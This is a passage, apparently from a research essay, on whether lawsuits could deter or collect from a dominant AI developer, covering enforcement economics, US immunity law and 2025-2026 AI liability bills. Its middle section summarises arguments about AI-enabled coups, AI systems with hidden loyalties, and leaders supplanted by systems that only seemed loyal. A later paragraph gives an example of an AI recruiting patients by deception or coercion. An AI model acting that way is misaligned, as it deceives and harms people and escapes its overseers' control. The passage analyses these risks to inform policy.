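| Units of output | X/S | Penalty needed under strict liability | Penalty needed under negligence | Penalty needed under inspection | Rules that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $200 | $500 million | $250 million | $10 million | All three |
| 15 million | $67 | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $30 million | Negligence and inspection |
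| 100 million | $10 | $10 billion | $5 billion | $200 million | Inspection only |
| 1 billion | $1 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion | None |

In the model, as a company grows, strict liability fails first, then negligence, then inspection. Penalties have to grow with the company because skipping the precaution saves a larger company more money. The amount a company must spend to escape a penalty stays the same because it depends on the official. A judge gives in when delay, attacks on the judge's reputation or complaints to superiors make enforcing the law more trouble than it is worth to the judge. Creating that much trouble costs a large company no more than it costs a small one.

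A company facing an equally strong opponent is an exception. Glaeser and Shleifer note that a corrupt judge can then auction the decision, so its price rises with the stakes. This fits O'Keefe's reply to Leike, since a powerful claimant makes escape more expensive for the company.

### Why wealth and higher damages may not help

The model weakens the argument that a rich winner would be easier to deter. In Shavell's account of the judgment-proof problem, a company ignores any harm beyond its assets, whereas in this model it ignores any penalty beyond X, the cost of escaping a judgment. A developer with $3 trillion that could escape any judgment for $5 billion would take the same care as one with only $5 billion to lose. In Ramakrishnan's example with four sets of safety measures, it would choose the basic measures, but a developer of the same size that expected to pay in full would choose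 the comprehensive ones.

Larger damages would not solve this, because a heavier punishment gives offenders more reason to pay for an escape. Glaeser and Shleifer make this argument against the economist Gary Becker's proposal to save on enforcement by catching few offenders and punishing them very heavily. Punitive damages for AI accidents could give a developer the same incentive if they pushed total damages above X. Weil's idea of attaching punitive damages to near misses should help, though, because near misses are more common than catastrophes, so each penalty can be smaller. If a company expected ten near misses for every catastrophe, each penalty could be about a tenth as large.

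The thresholds also depend on when the company pays to escape the penalty. Glaeser and Shleifer describe X as an investment made before any accident, but they compare it with the penalty, which fits a company that spends the money only after getting into trouble. If the company had to pay X in advance, it would compare X with the cost of obeying the law. In the numerical example, the thresholds would then fall to $2, $1 and $1, and liability would be much harder to defeat. An AI developer probably resembles the company that pays afterward, because it would build powerful AI and hire a large legal team for business reasons anyway, and could use both to fight a lawsuit when one came.

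The historical evidence fits the theory but has other explanations. Glaeser and Shleifer cite research by Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor, which found that families of workers killed in industrial accidents in the period received eight months' pay on average, and that about 40% received nothing. Some of this may reflect companies' influence over courts. But the law itself favored employers, since a family had to prove the company negligent and could lose if the worker or a colleague had also been careless.

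They also compare Poland and the Czech Republic, which had similar incomes in the 1990s. Poland adopted strict securities rules and created an independent commission to enforce them, and its stock market grew quickly. The Czech government left the job largely to the courts, and fraud helped destroy its market. The contrast fits what the model predicts for places with weak courts, though two countries are a very small sample.

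### Would AI make escape cheaper?

If AI cut the price of escape in the table from $1 billion to $100 million, only inspection would still deter the company with 5 million units of output, which all three rules deter at the higher price. No rule would deter the company with 100 million units. A tenfold fall in X has the same effect as a tenfold rise in S, and a winner might benefit from both.

AI will probably cut the cost of legal work. AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw* predicts that contracts and litigation will become cheaper, and cites a study in which AI tools sped up legal tasks by 12% to 32%. But claimants can use these tools too. If AI let a victim's lawyer read a million internal documents in an afternoon, a company could no longer win by giving the other side more documents than it can read, and X might rise.

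In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that consumers will gain much by default. They write that rules reserving legal practice for licensed lawyers may keep ordinary people from using AI for legal help. Lawfare's summary of their work also lists as obstacles the need for human oversight and "arms-race dynamics in litigation", in which each side uses its new abilities to make more work for the other.

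The licensing rules would hardly restrict an AI developer, because it already employs lawyers who can use whatever tools it gives them. A legal arms race would not favor either side if both had the same AI. But the winner of the race to advanced AI would by definition have better systems than its rivals, and could keep the best for its own use. Claimants might then face lawyers using a model that nobody would sell to the claimants. So AI could make it cheaper for the winner to avoid paying judgments, even while it made most other lawsuits fairer.

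Governments can make it harder for a company to outspend or overpower the courts. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret several early twentieth-century reforms as attempts to raise X or reduce S. Civil service rules made officials less dependent on political machines, and recall elections let voters remove judges who gave in to pressure. Breaking up the largest companies reduced their scale. A government worried about a winning AI developer could try similar measures, and could give judges and regulators strong AI systems.

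### Regulators can give in too

The model seems to imply that inspection should replace liability once companies become very large. Thomas and Thomas (2022), in *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, object that regulators can be subverted or biased just as courts can. They argue that neither is better in general, and that the details of an institution matter more than whether it is a court or an agency. One such detail is whether anyone else can contest the institution's decisions.

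Glaeser and Shleifer accept that companies can capture regulators, but expect less of it because smaller fines give companies less reason to try. They add that an agency is a stronger opponent in court than an individual victim. In the example above, strict liability needs a penalty 50 times as large as inspection does, so it would become the more robust rule only if subverting a regulator cost less than one-fiftieth as much as subverting a court. For negligence, the threshold is one twenty-fifth.

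That margin could be much smaller for AI. The assumption that inspectors catch half of all violations suits a factory, where they can check whether a machine has its safety guard. It may be far too optimistic for AI training, where outsiders would have trouble observing which precautions a developer takes. If inspectors caught only one violation in 20, the threshold would rise from $2 to $20 and the margin over strict liability would fall from 50 to five. A company that won over an agency's leadership might also escape all its future fines at once, but it would have to fight each lawsuit separately.

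The leading developer might also help write the rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company at the frontier could use temporary influence over national and international regulation to entrench its power.

Even if regulators are honest, inspection would make some companies take precautions that do nothing for them, because the regulator can't tell them apart from the others. If this were true of a fifth of the companies in the example, regulation would be worthwhile only if an accident did more than $125 of harm per unit, compared with $100 if the precaution helped everyone. This objection is unlikely to be decisive for the large harms that people fear from advanced AI.

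A captured or frightened agency can be worse than none. In 1992, the Russian government set up a commission to control monopolies, but the commission could not stand up to the largest enterprises. According to Glaeser and Shleifer, it instead drew up lists of small firms, such as bakeries, which often had to pay bribes to get off the lists. When X/S is below even the threshold for inspection, the model implies that a government should leave the harm alone, since companies would escape the rules anyway and waste money doing so. For AI, that could mean leaving enormous harm alone, which would give governments a strong reason to act before a developer reached that size.

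### Leaders who could seize power

A company that subverts justice still needs a court to dismiss the case or an official to overlook it, but a developer that could take control of the government would need neither. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power over a country, including an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects most likely to try.

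Their argument starts from the number of people that any ruler needs. Soldiers, civil servants and workers can refuse to cooperate, and this has limited what even dictators can do. If AI systems did those people's jobs and obeyed only a few leaders, the limit would disappear. The authors identify three developments that would raise the risk:

- Institutions could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to the people in charge.
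- Someone could build AI systems with hidden loyalties, which the institutions using them might not detect.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development.

Leaders of an AI project would be well placed for the last two, since they control how the systems are built and who can use them.

The argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in the areas that matter for seizing power, a level the authors considered far beyond the systems of April 2025. The first two dangers also require governments and armed forces to rely heavily on AI. The risk would be much higher if one project were well ahead of all others, because rivals with similar systems could keep each other in check. The authors do not assume that anyone knows how to make AI reliably obedient. Leaders might attempt a coup with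 systems that only appeared loyal, and then lose power to those systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares some of the critics' concern about AI companies' power. In an essay reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies among the dangers of advanced AI and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say.

### Obstacles to a corporate coup

On AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson discussed several weaknesses in the argument. Coups by companies have little precedent. The best-known cases involved rich American companies in much poorer countries, and Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a state. Arms manufacturers need soldiers to operate their weapons, and governments buy from several manufacturers. Davidson expects AI to weaken both protections, but this prediction about technology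 and markets could be wrong.

A company would also find secrecy harder than a head of state would. A president can claim legal authority over the armed forces and act in the open. A company has no such authority, so it would have to hide its plans from its own employees, outside testers and a military that already looks for foreign sabotage. Someone might discover the evidence years later. Davidson also pointed out that a modern military consists of many systems from different suppliers, and that controlling them all might be too difficult for one company.

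Rival developers are another check. If a government bought AI from two companies, each company's systems could test the other's, and a problem in one would not necessarily affect both. This protection depends on a second company staying close to the leader, so it would be weakest if one developer had won the race.

The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that fear might hold the company back, because a developer that had built an AI with hidden loyalties would have to wonder whether the AI was hiding something from the developer too. Davidson was not very reassured, because a company might have good evidence that its systems were loyal and might plan to deploy them widely anyway. But Davidson agreed that a company that took the danger seriously would be more hesitant.

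Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". It came from Davidson's guess that a couple of necessary steps each had a probability of around 40%. The figure covers attempts by the government as well as by companies, so it is not an estimate of how likely an AI company is to escape a judgment by force. It mainly shows that a researcher who has studied the problem closely considers a coup unlikely but well worth worrying about.

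### What damages would mean to such a developer

A developer able to take control of the state would have little reason to care about damages. If no officer could force it to pay, a $50 trillion judgment would deter it no more than a $50 billion one.

Having to pay money would also be much less of a punishment for people who controlled a government. They could change the law that created the debt, replace the judges or pay the creditors out of taxes. Anything they paid would be small compared with the power they had gained.

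Damages would add almost nothing to the risks of a failed coup, either. Its leaders could expect long prison sentences and the loss of their company, and a civil judgment would be unlikely to deter anyone willing to accept those risks. This is another form of the judgment-proof problem, since damages add little deterrence for people who already stand to lose everything.

A developer that could defy a court might not want to. Its leaders might believe in obeying the law, or they might pay a modest judgment to avoid alarming the government and their customers. Victims would then get their money, but only because the developer chose to pay.

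A creditor could also fail to collect long before anyone attempted a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company could unintentionally gain political power if a government came to depend on its AI for critical operations. If marshals and banks began to doubt that the government would back them against the developer, some might stop acting on court orders even without a threat from the developer.

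Higher damages could not restore that confidence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures that all work earlier. They want developers to audit their models for hidden loyalties and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. They also want governments to oversee frontier projects and buy military AI from more than one supplier. According to Forethought, these safeguards must be in place by the time AI could meaningfully assist a coup.

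## The view that governments would shield the winner

A government that relied on the winner for defense, intelligence or economic growth could lawfully remove the claim if it wanted the developer to keep its money. A marshal would then have no judgment to enforce, and the developer would not need to outspend or frighten a court. Nor would the developer need the strong form of decisive advantage, since it might only need to be a supplier that officials were afraid to lose.

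A government could protect the winner with an immunity or an indemnity. An immunity is a legal rule that bars a claim whatever its merits. An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's debt, so the victim can still sue but the government pays. US law already contains examples of both.

| Legal route | Whom it protects | Who pays the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign immunity, if the state nationalizes the project | The government and its employees | Nobody, unless the government consents to suits |
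| Government-contractor defense | A company that built what the government specified | Nobody |
| Immunity under the Defense Production Act | A company that obeyed a federal order | Nobody |
| Cap on liability | The company, for harm above the cap | The company, up to the cap |
| Indemnity | The company | The government |
| Statute that ends pending suits | The defendants that the legislature chooses | Nobody, unless the legislature creates a fund |

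### If the government took over the project

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for negligence by federal employees. If the government nationalized a developer and hired its staff, victims of later accidents would generally have to sue the government instead of the people who built the system.

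They would then face the act's discretionary-function exception, which keeps the government immune for policy choices. Courts ask whether the official had a choice, and whether it was the kind that involves weighing public policy. If both answers are yes, the claim fails even if the official chose badly.

The exception decided the largest early case under the act. In 1947, fertilizer made under a federal program exploded in the port of Texas City and killed more than 500 people. Victims claimed about $200 million. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court held that decisions about how to make and ship the fertilizer were discretionary, so the victims got nothing from the courts. Congress later paid them about $17 million.

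The exception would probably cover a decision to release a powerful model after limited testing, before a foreign rival released one, because officials would be weighing safety against national security. But it would not cover an official who skipped a test required by regulation, because the official would have had no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a similar claim proceed over a polio vaccine that regulators had allegedly licensed without the required test data. Detailed safety rules for a national AI project would therefore make it easier to sue the government.

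The act excludes punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has held that it excludes strict liability too. Weil relies most on these two tools, so the exclusions add to his doubts about using liability against governments. He points out that even if AI research stayed private, liability would do little to constrain officials who used the resulting systems.

Nationalization would not necessarily erase what the company already owed. If the government took the company's assets, the Constitution would require it to pay for them, and creditors could try to collect from that payment. If the government bought the shares, the company would still owe its debts, but creditors might have to argue about whether its property now belonged to the state. An ordinary private company has no sovereign immunity of its own. However, an English court once treated the East India Company as a sovereign in a dispute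 with the Nabob of the Carnatic, an Indian ruler.

### Work done for the government

A developer that stayed private could still share some of the government's protection. In 1983, a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that water pressure had held the escape hatch shut because it opened outward. A jury awarded $725,000.

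In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court set out the government-contractor defense. A supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The Court reasoned that the choice of design belonged to the government, and that without the defense, contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices.

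An AI developer might struggle to meet the first condition, because nobody specifies the billions of numbers in a trained model the way engineers specify the design of a hatch. An official who asked for the most capable system available would not have approved a precise design. The developer would have a better case if the government had chosen the training data or ordered it to remove a safeguard. The defense would not cover a model that the developer designed on its own and sold to the public, even if the armed forces also bought it.

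The Defense Production Act of 1950 is another way the government could shield a developer. It lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work. A company is not liable for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from obeying such an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This most clearly protects a company from claims by customers whose deliveries were late because the government came first. It is less clear whether the immunity also covers injuries to third parties, but the wording is broad enough for a developer to argue that it does.

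A developer would need an actual government order to claim that it acted at the government's direction. When the families of workers who died of COVID-19 sued the meat company Tyson Foods, Tyson argued that it had kept its plants open at the federal government's direction. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government had only encouraged Tyson to do so, and sent the cases back to state courts. An AI developer that rushed because officials kept talking about a race with China would be in a similar position.

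The act also does not require the government to reimburse a company for a settlement. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used by US forces in Vietnam, settled veterans' claims for $180 million. Two of them sought to recover their share from the government, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

### Caps and indemnities

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shows what Congress might do for an industry it wants to exist. Electric utilities would not build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them. The act limited their total liability for an accident to $560 million, of which private insurers would pay $60 million and the government the rest. The industry has since taken over the government's share for commercial plants. Each operator buys insurance, all of them contribute after a large accident, and the law caps their total liability at about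 $16 billion. Beyond that amount, Congress has promised only to consider what further help is needed. The Department of Energy still indemnifies the contractors that run its own nuclear sites.

The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because victims got something in return, including an assured fund. A court might therefore be less willing to uphold a cap for AI companies that gave victims nothing in return.

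A cap on liability weakens a developer's incentive to be careful, just as a lack of assets does. If the government paid for the harm above the cap, victims would be fully compensated, but the developer would be no more careful.

For some government work, officials would not need a new law to shield the developer. A 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, lets defense agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. The government could promise this in the contract years before any accident, so the developer would know during the race that taxpayers would pay.

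### Laws that ended lawsuits already in court

Congress can also shield a company after someone sues it. In January 2006, customers sued AT&T for allegedly helping the National Security Agency intercept calls and emails without warrants. More than 40 similar suits against telephone companies followed. Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the first suit that July, and AT&T appealed.

The appeal was still pending in July 2008, when Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act. The act required courts to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified either that the company had not helped or that it had acted on written assurances that the president had authorized the program and that the program was lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but did not have to decide whether the surveillance had been legal. The attorney general issued the certifications,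 Walker dismissed the suits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the central part of the law in 2011.

Supporters of the law argued that the companies had acted in good faith after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and might not help again if courts punished them for it. Officials could make the same argument for a developer whose models they used in intelligence or cyber defense. The argument would be harder to make for a developer that had harmed the public while pursuing its own business.

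The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 is a closer precedent for that situation. Cities and shooting victims had been suing gun makers over how they sold and marketed their products. The act barred most suits over crimes others committed with guns, and told courts to dismiss those already pending. One pending suit came from victims of a 1999 shooting at a Jewish community center in Los Angeles and the family of a postal worker killed the same day. An appeals court had allowed their case to continue in 2003. In 2009, the same court ruled that the act had ended their claims against Glock, but their claim against a Chinese manufacturer survived because the company lacked the federal license the act requires.

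An AI developer could ask for the same protection against claims over misuse, such as a terrorist's use of its model to design a weapon. The gun act still allows claims over defective guns and claims against companies that knowingly broke laws on sales or marketing. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued the gun maker Remington under the marketing exception, and its insurers agreed in 2022 to pay them $73 million.

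### When a judgment becomes safe

The Constitution stops Congress from doing this to a case that is over. In 1991, the Supreme Court shortened the time limit for some securities-fraud suits, and lower courts dismissed many pending cases as filed too late. Congress then passed a law telling the courts to reinstate them. One group of investors had not appealed the dismissal of their suit against Spendthrift Farm, a horse-breeding company, and they asked the court to reinstate it.

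In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that ordered courts to reopen cases they had finally decided. Congress can change the law for cases that are still pending, including those on appeal, and the appeals court must apply the new law. But once the last court has ruled, or the time to appeal has run out, Congress cannot order the courts to reopen the case. The law in *Plaut* would have helped the people suing, but the same principle protects a victim who has won.

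"Final" has a stricter meaning here than it does for collection. A creditor can sometimes start seizing property while an appeal is pending, but Congress can end the claim until the appeals are over. If it did, the developer could ask for the return of anything already seized. An appeal bond would not protect the creditor, because the bond provider promises to pay only if the judgment survives.

*Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016) concerned what Congress can do after that point. More than 1,000 victims of terrorism, including relatives of Marines killed in Beirut in 1983, held judgments against Iran and wanted to collect from about $1.75 billion in bond assets that Iran's central bank held through an account in New York. In 2012, while the case was in court, Congress passed a law that made the assets available to pay the judgments and identified the case by its docket number. The bank argued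 that Congress had decided the case for one side. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two, because Congress had changed the law and left the judge to apply it.

*Bank Markazi* confirms that a law can cover a single pending case, so Congress could protect the winning AI developer without shielding the whole industry. It also confirms that Congress can change, even after a judgment is final, which assets a creditor may seize. That change helped the creditors in *Bank Markazi*, but Congress might try to exempt a developer's data centers from seizure instead. The Court has not said whether Congress could make a final judgment worthless. A creditor would argue that this amounted to reopening the case, or that the government had taken the judgment and owed compensation for it.

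Injunctions are less secure than money judgments. If a court forbade a developer to run a model and Congress later made running it lawful, the court would have to reconsider its order, even if the case had ended years before.

### What this means for the timing of a suit

Congress could therefore intervene in a suit against an AI developer at any time from filing until the last appeal ends, even after a jury verdict for the victims. A developer that expected to become important to the government would have a further reason to appeal, because each extra year would give Congress another chance to do so.

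Suppose a developer would otherwise face a 90% chance of having to pay, but sees a one-in-three chance that Congress will end the suit first. The chance of collection then falls to 60%. If the developer could drag out the appeals until the chance of Congress ending the suit rose to two in three, the chance of collection would fall to 30%.

Claims over small accidents are safer because they are likely to finish sooner and because a government is less likely to rescue a developer that can easily pay. This supports Weil's idea of using near misses to make developers careful. A settlement is safer still once it has been paid. Victims who settle early for less would give up part of their claim to avoid the risk of losing all of it.

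### AI bills that would limit liability

The US AI bills of 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence of how willing politicians are to protect developers. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the federal bills described here.

The most protective was Illinois SB 3444, a state bill that State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026. According to PPC Land, it covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a developer would not be liable if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims of a catastrophe therefore could not sue such a developer for negligence alone, though victims of smaller incidents still could.

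OpenAI backed the bill. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for some harms to children, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and it was still in committee in April. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI said that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Secure AI opposes the bill and commissioned the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

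In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed the RISE Act. It would protect developers from many civil suits over AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers disclosed enough about how their systems worked.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a similar exchange. Developers that chose to meet the safety standards of a government-authorized private body would be immune from injury claims over customers' misuse of their models. Several such bodies would compete, with safeguards to keep them from attracting developers through lax oversight. The immunity would not cover civil rights or consumer protection claims. It would reward precautions, unlike immunity that Congress grants because it needs the company. But it would still block misuse claims against a certified developer that won the race,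 however rich it became.

### Federal bills that would override state law

Federal law could shield the winner by preempting, or displacing, state law, which is the basis for most injury claims in the United States. Congress left preemption of state AI laws out of two pieces of legislation in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December. But state legislators kept proposing new ways to sue, including several described in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026).

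In March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, and a group of House Democrats responded with a bill to protect the states' power to regulate, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

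The draft favored developers in some ways, but it also allowed federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put the caps in comparable state laws at $1 million to $3 million in total. Under the draft, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is still small for a company worth over a trillion dollars, and the money would go to the government rather than to victims.

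After criticism from the advocacy group Public Knowledge and others, the sponsors narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover, and introduced the new version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it leaves states in charge of child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and Public Knowledge now supports it. But the preemption still covers catastrophic harm, which matters most for collecting judgments.

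Whether federal preemption would stop injury claims depends on the statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. Federal law barred states from adding "requirements" for such devices, and the Supreme Court held that "requirements" included the duties courts enforce in injury suits. If Congress barred states from adding "requirements" for AI models that had passed a federal evaluation, it could end many negligence claims without mentioning liability. Congress could avoid that result by including a clause that preserved state injury law.

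### Bills that would extend liability

Other proposals would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car in a statement from his office. Under the bill, individuals, groups of victims, and state and federal attorneys general could sue in federal court. The bill's supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and several child-safety groups, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

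Under the act, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a business that used its AI may have to pay the victims in its place, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. The business could then try to recover the developer's share. This rule would give customers a reason to ask about a developer's finances before buying. But it would not help victims if Congress had made the developer immune, because the developer would be neither insolvent nor beyond the court's reach.

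In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, published a draft that combined new liability with partial preemption. It would also fine advanced developers at least $1 million a day for refusing federal evaluations, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, released a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, so that change would need legislation.

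The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, has advised Congress to adopt joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full damages from any one responsible party. It also suggests limiting powerful developers' ability to shift their costs to others by contract.

On October 1, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Six days later, Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

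### Where the politics stand

In 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that sources described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). It would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators had not published the text by mid-September. The bill's effect on victims would depend on whether they could sue over a breach of the design duty or only the government could.

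By October, the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They plan to pursue bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability once they take over in January, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

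The United States was already treating AI as a strategic technology in 2026, yet politicians in both parties were proposing to expose developers to more lawsuits. This is some evidence against the view that governments would shield the winner. However, those politicians were dealing with several competing companies and could have done without any one of them. Congress might act differently if a single developer ran systems that the armed forces could not replace.

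### Disasters can lead to harsher laws or to rescues

Past disasters suggest that public anger can overcome an industry's influence. In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, learned that their homes stood beside tons of buried chemical waste. Congress responded in 1980 with the Superfund law, which made companies strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste, including waste they had dumped lawfully decades earlier. In 1995, the successor to the company that had buried the waste agreed to pay the federal government $129 million. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress raised the limits on liability for spills and made shipowners prove they could pay.

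The Superfund law is especially relevant because it was retroactive. The power that lets Congress end a pending suit also lets it create new liability for past conduct, within constitutional limits. A developer that won the race could therefore owe more than anyone expected when it took the risk.

But Congress has also protected companies after a disaster. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage. It also set up a fund that paid victims and their families about $7 billion, on the condition that they gave up most of their rights to sue. Most people blamed the hijackers rather than the airlines, and the country needed the airlines to keep flying. Neither was true of Love Canal. Congress might therefore protect the developer after a terrorist attack carried out with an AI model, but an accident caused by the developer's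 own recklessness would be more likely to lead to a harsher law. If the government depended on the reckless developer, it would be under pressure both to protect the developer and to pass a harsher law.

### Courts in other countries

A US law that shields a company from lawsuits binds US courts but not foreign ones. Mexico sued US gun makers in Massachusetts over weapons smuggled to its drug cartels, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the 2005 act barred the suit. A Mexican court would not have had to apply that act, but to collect on its judgment, Mexico would have needed to find assets that its own officers could seize.

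A global AI developer would probably have such assets in Europe. A new EU product liability directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, expressly including software. Member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against its importer or authorized representative. Congress could not cancel those claims, and a developer that wanted to avoid them might have to give up European customers.

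Congress could still stop the victims from collecting in the United States. A 2010 law, the SPEECH Act, prevents American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that do not meet US standards on free speech, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI. A treaty on enforcing judgments would not prevent this, because American courts follow a later statute when it conflicts with an earlier treaty.

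Nationalization would give the winner some protection abroad as well, since countries usually grant each other's governments immunity for official acts, though often not for commercial ones. The US government could also threaten tariffs, or cut off access to the developer's systems, if a foreign court seized the developer's property. A small country that relied on those systems might leave the property alone.

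## Proposals to secure payment before the race ends

A victim who sues a developer now might win only after the developer has become too powerful to collect from, or after Congress has protected it. Some researchers would therefore make developers pay while they are still ordinary companies. Others would settle in advance who owes what, or build AI systems that refuse to help a developer defy a court.

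| Proposal | When money changes hands | Who holds it | What remains if the developer can later defy the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | After a small accident and a judgment | Victims, and perhaps a safety fund | Whatever they have already collected |
| Compulsory insurance | In advance, as premiums | An insurer | The insurer's promise to pay, up to a limit |
| Fee for each training run | Before training | The state | All the fees paid so far |
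| Shared residual liability | After a disaster | Rival developers, until they have to pay | A claim against the rivals, under some versions |
| Windfall Clause | After enormous profits | The developer, until it pays | A contract claim against the winner |
| Law-following AI | Never | Nobody | AI systems that refuse to help, unless the developer retrains them |

### Why courts cannot simply freeze the money

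The most direct solution would be for a court to freeze part of the developer's money as soon as a victim sues. English courts have done this since 1975 with an order called a Mareva injunction. The claimant must show a good arguable case and a serious risk that the defendant will otherwise move or spend the assets, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *The Second Circuit Extends Grupo Mexicano to Bar Pre-judgment Asset Freezes*.

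American federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, S. A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc.* (1999). A Mexican holding company in financial trouble had missed an interest payment on an unsecured debt to investment funds and planned to hand its most valuable assets to its Mexican creditors. The funds sued, and a trial judge froze the assets until the case was over. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the judge had no power to do so in a suit for money, mainly because English courts did not issue such orders when the United States adopted its Constitution.

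Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. The company had no plausible defense and was quickly spending its only remaining asset, so without the freeze the funds would have won a worthless judgment. Ginsburg suggested that eighteenth-century judges may not have needed such orders, because wealth moved slowly then.

Federal courts can still freeze assets for a claimant who has a lien (a right over particular property as security for a debt) or a claim to particular property. A person injured in an accident usually has neither. State procedures for seizing property at the start of a suit reach only property within the court's territory, and California normally limits them to contract claims for a definite sum. Okazaki (2026), in *The Chancellor's Reach*, argues that federal courts should regain the power to freeze assets in cross-border cases, because an order addressed to the defendant can cover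 property anywhere. Congress could also grant this power.

Even a Mareva injunction might not help against a developer that goes on to win the race. A developer worth $3 trillion and facing a $50 billion claim could reply that it would still have plenty of money when the case ended. The victim's main fear would be that the developer could by then refuse to pay, which the English test does not cover. If a judge did freeze $50 billion at an outside bank, the victim would depend on the bank's cooperation instead of the developer's.

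### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. A court that awarded damages for a near miss would add the value of the uninsurable risk the developer had taken.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it recruits some through deception or coercion, and they fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and was lucky that its failure did limited damage.

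Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each victim would receive:

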